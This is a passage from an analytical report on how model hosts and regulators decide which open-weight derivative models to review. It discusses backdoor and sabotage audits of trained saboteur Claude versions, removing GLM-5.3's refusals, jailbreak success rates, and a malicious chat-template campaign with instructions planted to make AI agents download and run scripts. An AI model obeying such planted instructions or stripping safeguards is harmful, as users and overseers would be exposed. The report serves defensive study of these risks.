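Other methods need different information instead of the training data. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compares the answers of the base model and the fine-tune, but the auditor needs a list of possible tasks that includes the one the attacker poisoned. *SilentCall* (2026) compares a suspect's weights with those of a harmless model trained with the same recipe, which a host often doesn't know. The weight-based method in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) had an AUROC of only 0.232 for backdoors, so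 it mostly ranked backdoored models as safer than the others. Adding examples of backdoored models to its references raised the AUROC to 0.721.

An agent might also recover some of the missing information from the model itself. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that changes in a model's activations can reveal the subject of narrow training, which the agent could then use to choose its questions. Nobody has tested whether this improves a risk score on a mixture of harmful and harmless derivatives.

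### When averages hide the evidence

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did include harmless models. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher who didn't know which models were which had two hours to examine the results, and he classified all five models correctly.

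The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating conversations individually, but the averages obscured them because even the harmless models often behaved oddly. The researcher found these conversations by reading the ones with the highest scores. Public fine-tunes are likely to behave oddly too, so a host should keep each model's worst few conversations along with its average score.

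### Cost per audit

When Egler and colleagues' agent has the training data and can question the model, an audit takes about 24 steps and several minutes, and costs about $1. The average fine-tune in their study cost $120 to make. At $1 each, auditing every new Qwen derivative on Hugging Face would cost about $200 a day, and auditing every new model on the site would cost roughly $1 million a year. A host would also have to pay for loading and running the models. Benchmarks and summaries add to the price, and pooling ten audits multiplies it by at least ten. Treutlein and colleagues' procedure is closer to a full review, because it uses thousands of conversations and a human reader.

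The $1 audit includes reading the training data. Without that data, the agent can only ask questions and its AUROC is 0.563, which makes even $1 hard to justify. A host with a limited budget would do better to use these audits first on derivatives whose makers have published their training data.

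## How hosts and regulators choose what to review

Today's selection rules are much cruder than the scores researchers have tested. Hosts mostly examine a model after someone complains about it or a scanner finds suspicious code in its files. Regulators look at how capable a base model is or how much computing power was used to modify it.

### Rules about purpose

Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, an independent service that archives companies' terms, records no change to it up to 21 October 2026 (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy restricts content designed to damage systems, gain unauthorised access to them or generate malicious code. According to ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, clear violations are subject to immediate action. The policy also restricts sexual content made without consent and bans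 all sexual content involving minors. Another clause archived by ConductAtlas lets the company moderate other kinds of content as machine learning advances. Hugging Face can remove a model, block access to it or close the uploader's account. The uploader can complain to the company or go to an outside dispute body.

Because the hacking rule covers content "designed" for harm, a reviewer has to judge what the maker intended. A capable model that doesn't refuse requests will probably write malware if asked, but its maker may only have wanted it not to refuse harmless questions. GitHub, a site for sharing code, gives more guidance on judging intent. Under its *Synthetic media and AI tools* policy, reviewers consider how a project is configured and marketed, its documentation, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers offer.

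Reviewers can apply a rule like this by reading a model's page, without running the model. It catches models whose makers advertise a harmful purpose, but would miss the same weights if the maker described them more vaguely.

### One removal among thousands

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The derivative's maker had removed the model's refusals and marketed the result for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same account still offered another GLM-5.3 derivative without refusals, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts were still advertising models for offensive hacking, and the makers of one such model claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware. In July, the site had more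 than 6,500 models tagged as uncensored or similar, and many were still there in November.

Hugging Face did not answer when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model sold for cyberattacks and left others up. Its policy would allow it to remove a model built for hacking and keep a general uncensored one, but that doesn't explain why other models advertised for hacking stayed up. Perhaps nobody had reported them, or the company had tested the removed model and found it more dangerous. Other model makers can't tell which, so they can learn only to choose a less explicit name.

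The removal came about a month after Nvidia announced it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Qazinform's *Download AI models before it's too late*, citing a security publication, reports that the model had violated the content policy and that no evidence linked its removal to Nvidia. *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive promised the site would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem". The archived policy was unchanged seven weeks after the announcement.

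### Who can start a review

Any Hugging Face user can report a model from the menu on its page. The site's *Moderation* guide lists four reasons for reporting, which are an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else. The report then opens a public discussion. Other users can see the warning and add evidence, but the uploader can see it too and has time to copy the files elsewhere before anyone decides what to do. A person whose face is reproduced by a sexual deepfake model may also prefer not to draw public attention to it.

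Journalists and watchdogs have also started reviews. In July 2025, after Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* and its reporters had sent Hugging Face the links, the site removed some, but not all, of the models in the article. A year later, a European watchdog tested nine of the site's top image tools and found that seven would undress a woman when given a plain prompt, according to Stan (2026), *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*.

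Outsiders tend to find models that are popular, openly labelled or easy to demonstrate in a news story. They are unlikely to report a coding assistant that has accidentally been trained to stop refusing harmful requests, because its users ask for code and never see the change. A medical assistant that gives subtly bad advice is even less likely to be reported, since the people who rely on it may not know the advice is wrong.

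Reports also arrive late. On one day in November 2026, attackers put up at least 3,501 fake pages on Hugging Face that led visitors to password-stealing software. These were pages for demonstrating applications, not models. Hugging Face disabled them after a security company reported them, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. The security company's researchers think the attackers expected each batch to last only a couple of days and had the next one ready.

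A host could shorten the delay by checking the models that are gaining popularity fastest. In spring 2026, a malicious copy of an OpenAI privacy tool reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the attackers probably inflated the numbers to make the tool look trustworthy. Anyone reviewing the trending list that day would have seen the tool, whether or not the downloads were real. But attackers could also inflate the counts of harmless models to use up reviewers' time.

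Commercial pressure can also decide what a host removes. Civitai banned models of real people because payment processors demanded changes, and its users then re-uploaded many of them to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this as an organised effort to preserve the models. The ban therefore added to Hugging Face's review backlog. If hosts shared digital fingerprints of the files they banned, they could detect exact copies when users uploaded them elsewhere.

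### Scanning files for malicious code

Hugging Face's routine security checks look for code that could harm a user's computer. Some model files use the pickle format, which can run Python code when someone loads the file. eSafety's *Hugging Face*, a guide from Australia's online safety regulator, says that the security company Protect AI scans models for malicious code and that users can see the results before downloading. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, an older article, Hugging Face usually flags a problem but leaves the model on the site.

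Scanners can miss malicious models stored in unusual formats. heise's *Hugging Face* describes two malicious models that passed every check. Their makers had compressed the files in a non-standard way, and one scanner apparently didn't recognise the format.

A larger search in November 2026 covered 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads between them. That count covers only the kinds of attack that the researcher's tool can recognise. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), a Russian news story, describes two campaigns. In one, attackers hid a Windows program inside a model file and altered the chat template, the text that sets how a conversation is presented to the model. The model answered normally, except that each reply began with a command that would start the hidden program if the user ran it. In the other, attackers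 hid instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script.

Behavioural tests would miss this attack if the host loaded only the weights and supplied its own template, because the model behaves normally without the altered template. The host would have to test the model exactly as uploaded.

These scans check for instructions that the computer would execute and don't show how a model behaves. Removing a model's refusals changes its weights but adds no code, so even a perfect malware scanner would pass the altered file if the original was clean. Sonatype's *Open source ML/AI models* similarly notes that training data can be harmful even when a model's files contain no malware.

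### Voluntary scores

RiskRubric, launched in September 2025 by the Cloud Security Alliance and several security companies, tests how models behave. It uses automated attacks, reliability tests, code scans and a documentation review to score each model on transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. It then combines these scores into a grade from A to F.

A grade like this suits a company choosing between well-known models better than a host looking for dangerous ones. High scores on some of the six qualities can offset low scores on others, so an uncensored model that runs reliably and has thorough documentation could get a better grade than its safety score alone would give it. A host would do better to use the safety and security scores separately. A base model's grade can't replace testing its derivatives.

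Nvidia has announced its own set of tests, Model Risk Bench, which covers flattery, insecure code and harmful behaviour. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia debuts new AI models at GTC Washington* presents it as a tool for analysing models and doesn't connect it with uploads to Hugging Face. If Nvidia ran it on those uploads, the number of derivatives it tested would depend on cost.

### Compute and capability thresholds

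The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as keeping technical documentation. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model counts as a provider if the modification used more than one third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for an original that counts as posing systemic risk and one third of 10²³ for any other.

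Removing refusals takes far less. When Anthropic researchers removed them from GLM-5.3, they used about 2,200 hours of processor time costing roughly $4,400, according to ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ*. If each processor managed 10¹⁵ operations a second, near the peak for a common data-centre chip, the total was

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.9 × 10²¹ operations.

For an original trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, more than 400 times what the edit used. Reaching it at the same speed and price would cost about $1.9 million. The edit would also fall short of the lower substitute threshold, 3.3 × 10²², by a factor of four. Fine-tuning a small model on 100 harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did, takes far less compute than the edit.

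The guidelines determine who has legal duties, so it makes sense for their threshold to pick out people who have done enough training to produce something close to a new model. But the threshold would often be misleading as a ranking of risk. A university that spent millions improving a model's Portuguese could cross it, while someone who spent $4,400 removing the same model's refusals would not.

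Toh and Jain (2026) propose using training compute only to set a minimum level of control in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. Their scheme also considers a system's measured capabilities, how independently it can act, how serious its field of use is, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest result decides the tier, so a good result on one factor can't offset a bad result on another. The safety criteria include whether a model's safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. However, the scheme is for deciding who may have access to a system, and Toh and Jain don't explain how a regulator would assess thousands of derivatives already in circulation.

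Public bodies can also choose base models by capability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability on 17 September 2026. Twelve days later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which sells competing closed models, but the separate government assessment makes their concern about the model's capability harder to dismiss. A host can use results like these to justify reviewing GLM-5.3 derivatives before those of a weaker model, but it needs other information to decide which GLM-5.3 derivative to review first.

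### Safety cards

Another proposal is to make publishers supply better information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a model card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

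That 75.2% is far above the 2.2% of models for which Chakraborti and colleagues found a description of risks or limitations. The two studies measured different things, and a card can mention safety without reporting any tests. Much of the gap is probably also because the higher figure covers the most popular models, many of them from large companies. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between downloads and the amount of safety documentation, but only within the top 500. Across the whole site, popular models may well be better documented than obscure ones.

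One proposal is a standard "safety card" designed to stay useful as people modify and republish a model. The card would record the model's origins, including the models that generated its training data or gave feedback during training. It would also record where the model's safety training came from, how the model behaved in realistic attempts at misuse, and its known failures. Benchmark scores would be optional. A reviewer could use the record of origins to group copies with their originals and choose the right base model for comparing weights.

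One objection is that people who make harmful models won't describe them honestly. Chae and colleagues accept that publishers may disclose selectively, but argue that this would be harder to keep up if the model card, use policy and licence all had to agree. They also suggest outside audits and checks by the host. The consistency argument is weak for a derivative from an anonymous account, since one person can write three consistent but false documents.

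Checks by the host are more promising, because some false entries are easy to expose. A host can compare a derivative's weights with those of its declared parent. If a card claims that the model refuses 90% of harmful requests, the host can send it 36 such requests and expect about 32 refusals. If the model refuses only 18, the claim is almost certainly false.

The cards might help most with developers who mean no harm. If the host required a short safety test before publication, a developer whose model had accidentally stopped refusing harmful requests would find out and could fix it. Someone hiding a backdoor could pass the same test, so a good card should not exempt a model from later review.

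A host would probably have to impose the requirement itself. Chae and colleagues point out that the EU's duty to give documentation to downstream developers generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk. Licences are little help either, since 61.4% of the 500 models have permissive ones, which allow almost no restrictions on use.

### The case against heavier review

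Hugging Face's own experience is a strong argument for open models. When AI agents attacked the company in July 2026, the safeguards on American models hindered its defence, and it turned to a Chinese open-weight model, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*, identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and notes that the US was considering a ban on open weights at the time. Help Net Security reported that Nvidia and other companies formed an alliance that month to promote open models for cyber defence. The episode shows that refusals can delay defenders in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for leaving derivatives unreviewed, because the accounts describe GLM-5.2 itself, not a version with its refusals removed.

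A slow or strict review could reduce other benefits of open weights. Toh and Jain want to keep the most capable models off public sites, but they acknowledge that open weights allow private use on people's own machines, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent auditing. They also cite a 2024 US government report, written before models had GLM-5.3's hacking ability, which concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. The report recommended building the capacity to monitor them, and choosing derivatives for review is a form of monitoring.

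Review burdens people who have done nothing wrong. In the hypothetical queue of 10,000 derivatives, 350 of the 500 flagged models were harmless, so if a host held back every flagged model until someone had reviewed it, most of the delays would affect harmless work. Small teams and volunteers would find the process hardest, because they have the least time for forms and appeals.

Some people also dispute that a model without refusals is harmful. The developer of an automated removal tool told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes that from offering the finished model to everyone. His argument is stronger for large models than for small ones. Few casual users have the skill or the $4,400 to alter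 GLM-5.3, whereas removing a small model's refusals is cheap and gives access to less capability.

Fear of removals can make review harder, because hosts can't review private copies and a maker who expects a model to be removed has less reason to describe it honestly. Qazinform reports that bloggers have urged people to save open models, including GLM-5.3, before Hugging Face shuts down or restricts access. Hugging Face's chief executive has replied that the site isn't going anywhere.

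Most of these objections concern restricting models, and a host can review a model without restricting it. After a review, the host could correct a misleading description, add a warning or ask the maker to restore the refusals. It could also require users to accept conditions before downloading, as they already must for the GLM-5.3 derivative that stayed on the site.

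## Why labels for derivative models are scarce and misleading

A host that has removed some models and kept others could train a risk score on its own decisions. The score would reproduce those decisions, so it would help only if they were right about harm. But few derivatives have a recorded verdict, and the existing verdicts are about different things.

### What "harmful" can mean

Calling a derivative "harmful" could mean that it answers dangerous requests, or that it does so more often than its base model. It could also mean that its maker intended harm, that it broke a host's rules, or that someone used it to hurt somebody. A derivative can be harmful in one of these senses but not another. For example, a model sold for hacking can break a host's rules even if it isn't capable enough to help a hacker.

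A host can collect five kinds of label.

| Label | What it measures | Models that lack it | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader's tag | How the maker describes the model | Models that lost refusals by accident, or whose makers hide the change | Misses undeclared harm, and includes tagged models that still refuse |
| Known training data | What the maker trained the model on | Most public fine-tunes | Errs both ways, because harmless data can weaken refusals and harmful data may have little effect |
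| Benchmark result | Answers to one set of requests in one set-up | Nearly all derivatives | Misses rare or triggered behaviour, and can count nonsense as harm |
| Host's removal | The host's decision under its own rules | Models nobody reported, and copies on other accounts | Misses most harm, and includes removals for unrelated reasons |
| Documented misuse or incident | A harm or harmful use that someone publicly linked to the model | Nearly all, especially models people run privately | Misses most harm, and can blame a model for what a user or application did |

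Tags are the most plentiful label, but they overstate how consistently models comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj's 2025 survey, which 10a Labs cites in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, found that uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of such requests.

Benchmark-based labels are less objective than they look, because a host has to turn a percentage into a yes or no. Suppose the host labels a derivative harmful if it answers more than 20 of 100 dangerous requests. A model whose true rate is exactly 20% would get the label nearly half the time, and differences between judges and random seeds add further variation. Researchers often don't report this kind of uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

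Removals can give nearly identical models opposite labels. If a host removes an uncensored original but leaves up two copies on other accounts, the training data for a removal-based risk score will include the original as a harmful example and the copies as apparently harmless ones.

### Misuse in public applications

10a Labs also searched GitHub for evidence of how people use uncensored models. It found 44,705 candidate repositories, of which 1,643 were applications that include, recommend or default to an uncensored model. A language model classed 411 of these (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware, or producing content that depends on missing safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes, and nobody checked its classifications by hand.

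The data contain no confirmed harmless applications, and they describe what developers built without showing whether anyone was hurt. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars (bookmarks by GitHub users), an average of about seven each, so many probably have few users. The count is also incomplete, because GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search and 10a Labs could not see private applications.

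Conclusions about a particular model are even harder to draw. One family of uncensored models is used in 499 of the applications (30%). 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's inclusion in the catalogue of a popular program for running models locally. That program appears in the documentation of 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%. If a host labelled models by the number of malicious applications using them, the labels would partly measure how easy the models are to install.

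The malicious part may also lie outside the model. 10a Labs describes one developer who built two hacking tools on the same uncensored model. Tools like these are conventional applications that their makers adapt for malicious use through prompts, connected software and the interface, without further changing the weights. Labelling the model harmful would be reasonable if the label means "useful to criminals", but a search for models with similar weights wouldn't find what the developer added.

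### Whether incident databases identify derivatives

Public incident databases contain more direct evidence of harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes two of the best known. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that uses clusters of news articles about the same event. It separates incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI could plausibly lead to harm. If a journalist showed that a derivative can write ransomware, that would probably be a hazard, while an attack with that ransomware would be an incident.

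These databases rarely seem to identify the derivative involved. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) found that existing databases lack details such as version numbers. An entry can therefore identify a derivative only if the news story or the person who submitted the report named it. Even an exact name might not distinguish the original from its copies. Some entries don't concern a model's behaviour, such as the AIAAIC database's entry on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre.

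The databases are also tiny compared with a model hub. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 657 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 905 in AIAAIC in May 2024. Anyone can report to either, but neither offers an incentive to do so. Even if all 1,562 entries had concerned different derivatives, they would cover about one in 2,000 of the models now on Hugging Face. Both databases have grown since, but they are still far smaller than the hub. *A pragmatic classification framework* suggests treating incident counts as a reasonable lower bound on most forms of harm. A government could use that bound, but it doesn't help a host decide which of two models to review first.

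Mandatory reporting will probably add few labels for derivatives. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the new legal definitions. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires actual harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. California requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the EU duty falls on providers of systems with systemic risk. Someone who removes a model's refusals uses far too little computing power to count as its provider under the EU guidelines, and a hobbyist is unlikely to count as a frontier developer in California.

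Sidhu and colleagues propose a standard reporting template. To produce labels for derivatives, any such template would need to record the exact file, for instance by its digital fingerprint, because different derivatives can share a name and copies of the same file can have different names.

### Why private use leaves no record

For models that companies run themselves, Sidhu and colleagues describe filters that check requests and answers immediately, slower classifiers that re-examine flagged conversations, and monitors that search the logs later. Even these miss many incidents. The paper cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest.

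The host of a derivative model can record a download, but it can't monitor how the model is used on someone's own computer. The prompts and answers stay on that machine, if the software saves them at all. Investigators can't tell from a fraudulent email which model wrote it, so they might need the offender's computer to find out. Some people never download the model. 10a Labs found 110 application repositories that mention connecting to the messaging service Telegram, where people can use an uncensored model without visiting the host.

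A host could learn more if the software reported its users' conversations, but this would remove the privacy that leads many people to run models locally, and anyone planning a crime could switch the reporting off. Documented misuse therefore over-represents public tools and careless users, and a model may have been misused many times even if no incidents are known.

### When only reviewed models have labels

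Full reviews produce better labels, but only for the models that reviewers choose. Suppose a host has 1,000 coding assistants, reviews the 40 that users complained about, and finds that 20 are harmful. If 48 of the 960 unreviewed models are also harmful, the true share is 6.8%. The host would estimate 50% if it counted only the reviewed models, and 2% if it treated all the others as harmless.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) illustrates it with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases them. The judge may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, so released and detained defendants can differ even when their records look alike. Reviewers create the same problem when they choose a model because its description seems evasive but record only its base model and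 tags. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the available data come from the same decision process that the new system is supposed to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution uses differences between decision-makers. Suppose a host randomly assigns 1,000 derivatives to each of two reviewers, and Anna sends 200 to full review while Ben sends 50. The host then uses its risk score to pick the 50 riskiest of Anna's 200, which all have labels. If 20 of those 50 are harmful, compared with 12 of Ben's 50, Anna's selection followed by the score probably works better than Ben's judgement for the same number of reviews. The host still learns nothing about the 800 models that Anna passed over.

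A common correction gives extra weight to reviewed models that resemble unreviewed ones. It fails for any type of model that nobody reviews, because there are no reviewed examples to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes filling some gaps by treating experts' consistent decisions as correct. This could work where the experts have good reasons to agree, but with derivatives it could produce thousands of false labels if reviewers all overlook the same risk. If every reviewer skips ordinary coding assistants, the method would label them harmless, including those that accidentally lost their tendency to refuse harmful requests.

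### Known harmful models but no confirmed harmless ones

Hosts often have a list of known harmful models and a much larger set they know nothing about. Statisticians call these positive and unlabelled data. Training a risk score with the unlabelled models marked as harmless means using any undiscovered harmful models among them as examples of safe ones.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed when this mistake is fairly easy to correct. Let y = 1 if a derivative is really harmful and s = 1 if someone has labelled it harmful. As before, x stands for its observable features. If every harmful derivative has the same chance c of getting a label, then

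P(s = 1 | x) = c × P(y = 1 | x).

A derivative gets the label only if it is harmful and someone then discovers it, so the probability of a label is the probability of harm multiplied by c, the probability that a harmful model is discovered. A classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled models will therefore underestimate the probability of harm by the factor c, but it will still rank the models correctly. The host can estimate c by averaging the classifier's output over known harmful models held out of training. In an artificial example where Elkan and Noto had labelled a fifth of the positive points, 20 held-out labelled points gave an estimate of 0.193, close to the true 0.2.

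The same correction applies to precision. In the invented queue of 10,000 derivatives, the screen flags 500, of which 150 are harmful. If the host knows about a random fifth of the harmful ones, it recognises only 30 and calculates a precision of 6%. Dividing that by 0.2 gives the true precision of 30%.

Elkan and Noto also tested their methods on a specialised protein database, using 4,906 records from a general database as the unlabelled examples. An earlier manual check had found that 348 of these (7%) also belonged in the specialised database. Anyone who treated the general records as negatives would have counted some correct discoveries as errors.

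The correction works only if all harmful models are equally likely to be found, which is clearly false on a model hub. Models openly described as uncensored are easier to find than those that became harmful by accident. Here is an invented example of the result.

| Kind of derivative | Really harmful | Harmful ones with a label | All models with a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised as uncensored | 80% | 50% | 40% |
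| Role-play | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Coding, from a fragile base model | 50% | 2% | 1% |

A classifier trained on these labels would rank the role-play models above the coding models, although the coding models are five times as likely to be harmful. Dividing every probability by the same constant c would not change this order. UFinder has this weakness because its known uncensored models came from a public directory or from the makers' own tags.

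*Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* notes that existing methods for biased labels require either each harmful example's chance of discovery or restrictive assumptions about it. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that the usual measures of a score's performance are biased on positive-unlabelled data, and that researchers can correct them if they know what share of the unlabelled examples is positive. A host would have to review a random sample to learn that share.

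### Scores that learn from their own choices

A host that retrains its risk score on the latest reviews can make the bias in its labels worse. The host uses the score to choose which models to review, and the labels from those reviews then affect which models it chooses next. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed this loop for police patrols, modelling it as draws of coloured balls from an urn.

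Their model also applies to safety review. Suppose a reviewer examines one derivative a day from one of two categories. In category A, 10% of derivatives are harmful, and in category B, 11% are. To choose the category, the reviewer draws a ball from an urn, where each colour stands for one category, and then puts the ball back. If the derivative is harmful, the reviewer adds another ball of the same colour. Ensign and colleagues proved that category B's share of the balls approaches 100%, even though the categories are almost equally harmful. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on the starting balls and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely, including one that sends 95% of reviews to a single category.

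The result for rates of 10% and 11% describes the very long run. In this model, the number of B balls grows roughly as the number of A balls to the power 1.1. From an even start, it would typically take billions of discoveries for A's share to fall to 10%. A host will never do that many reviews, so early luck matters more to a host than whether A or B eventually dominates. If the rates are 5% and 10%, the imbalance develops much faster, often within about a hundred discoveries.

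Independent reports reduce the problem. Suppose residents' reports, or users' reports on a model hub, reflect the true rates. Category A should get 47.6% of the reviews, in proportion to its share of the harm. By Ensign and colleagues' formula, it would eventually get 46.4% if reports and the reviewer's own discoveries had equal weight in the records, 37.6% if reports had a tenth of the total weight, and 9% if they had a hundredth. Real reports would help less, because users mostly report popular or openly labelled models.

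Police departments and hosts also have different aims. Ensign and colleagues wanted to send officers to each area in proportion to its crime, whereas a host may reasonably send most of its reviewers to the category where they find the most harm. But the host then learns almost nothing about the neglected category, and won't notice if the models in it become more harmful.

### What a clean test can establish

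Repeated testing can produce "harmless" labels, but they are only as good as the tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a worrying rate p and an acceptable rate rp, where r is below 1. After n independent tests without a harmful answer, the odds in favour of the worrying rate change by the factor

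Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]ⁿ.

A factor near zero is strong evidence of safety, and a factor of 1 is no evidence at all.

Suppose a reviewer thinks a model's rate of harmful answers is equally likely to be 1% or 0.5%, and the model passes all 520 requests in AdvBench. Λ is about 0.073, so the probability that the rate is 1% falls from 50% to about 7%. For a rarer harm, with possible rates of 0.01% and 0.005%, the same result gives a Λ of 0.974, and the probability of the higher rate falls only from 50% to 49.3%.

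The clean result is weak evidence because it is likely under both hypotheses. In 520 requests, the reviewer would expect only 0.05 harmful answers at a rate of 0.01%, and 0.026 at a rate of 0.005%. But someone who sent the model a million such requests would get about 100 harmful answers at the higher rate. If one of those answers could contribute to a catastrophe, the clean test would give little reassurance.

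Rearranging the formula gives the number of clean tests needed to change the odds by a factor τ, approximately

n = −ln τ / [p(1 − r)].

With r = 0.5, cutting the odds to a tenth takes 458 tests for a 1% harm and about 46,000 for a 0.01% harm. Kaur takes 100,000 tests as a practical limit. A clean result from that many tests can't halve the odds if the worrying rate is below about 0.0014%. A different r would change these numbers, but comparing the worrying rate with zero harm would only halve the number of tests.

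A single failure can be more informative than a clean test. In the rare case, one harmful answer in 520 nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. In the common case it lowers those odds, because a model with a 1% rate would normally give about five. In either case, a reproducible harmful answer shows that the model can produce it, a possibility that no clean test can rule out.

These calculations assume that the requests are independent and resemble real use. Many benchmarks contain variations of the same few requests, so 520 prompts may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. When Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, benchmark requests were about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. But the real queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the benchmarks may still resemble actual attacks.

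Better testing can raise the ceiling without more prompts. Kaur illustrates this with a skilled tester who is assumed to succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed attempt by this tester would cut the odds that a model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. The same reduction would take about 4,400 clean prompts for a harm with a 0.1% rate. A tester's whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

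### Forecasting failures that tests have not produced

A test can show how likely a model is to fail as well as whether it did. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, even if the model had never given one. They found that the highest probabilities in a sample of requests rise predictably as the sample grows.

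The method gives each request a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), where p is the request's probability of producing a harmful answer. It then fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test, relating ψ to the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger sample. Suppose the most dangerous request in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. Along the line through these two points, −ln p falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in the number of requests, from 9.2 to 6.9, 5.2 and 3.9. The most dangerous request in 100,000 should therefore have a chance of about 2%.

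Jones and colleagues tested this forecasting method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. For the most dangerous request, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten across all combinations of sample sizes. The method underestimated that risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Although these errors are large, a reviewer learns more from such a forecast than from a clean pass alone.

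Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one particular harmful text. This measurement suits hosts because they have the weights, so they can calculate the probability for any derivative in a single pass, without generating the text. Checking for any harmful answer, rather than one particular text, takes much more computation. In a smaller test of that kind, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests.

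The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's answers, though attackers do. The researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in requests, and only on Claude models. A host also doesn't know how many requests people will send to a derivative they run on their own computers, so it doesn't know how far to extrapolate.

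### Better labels and their costs

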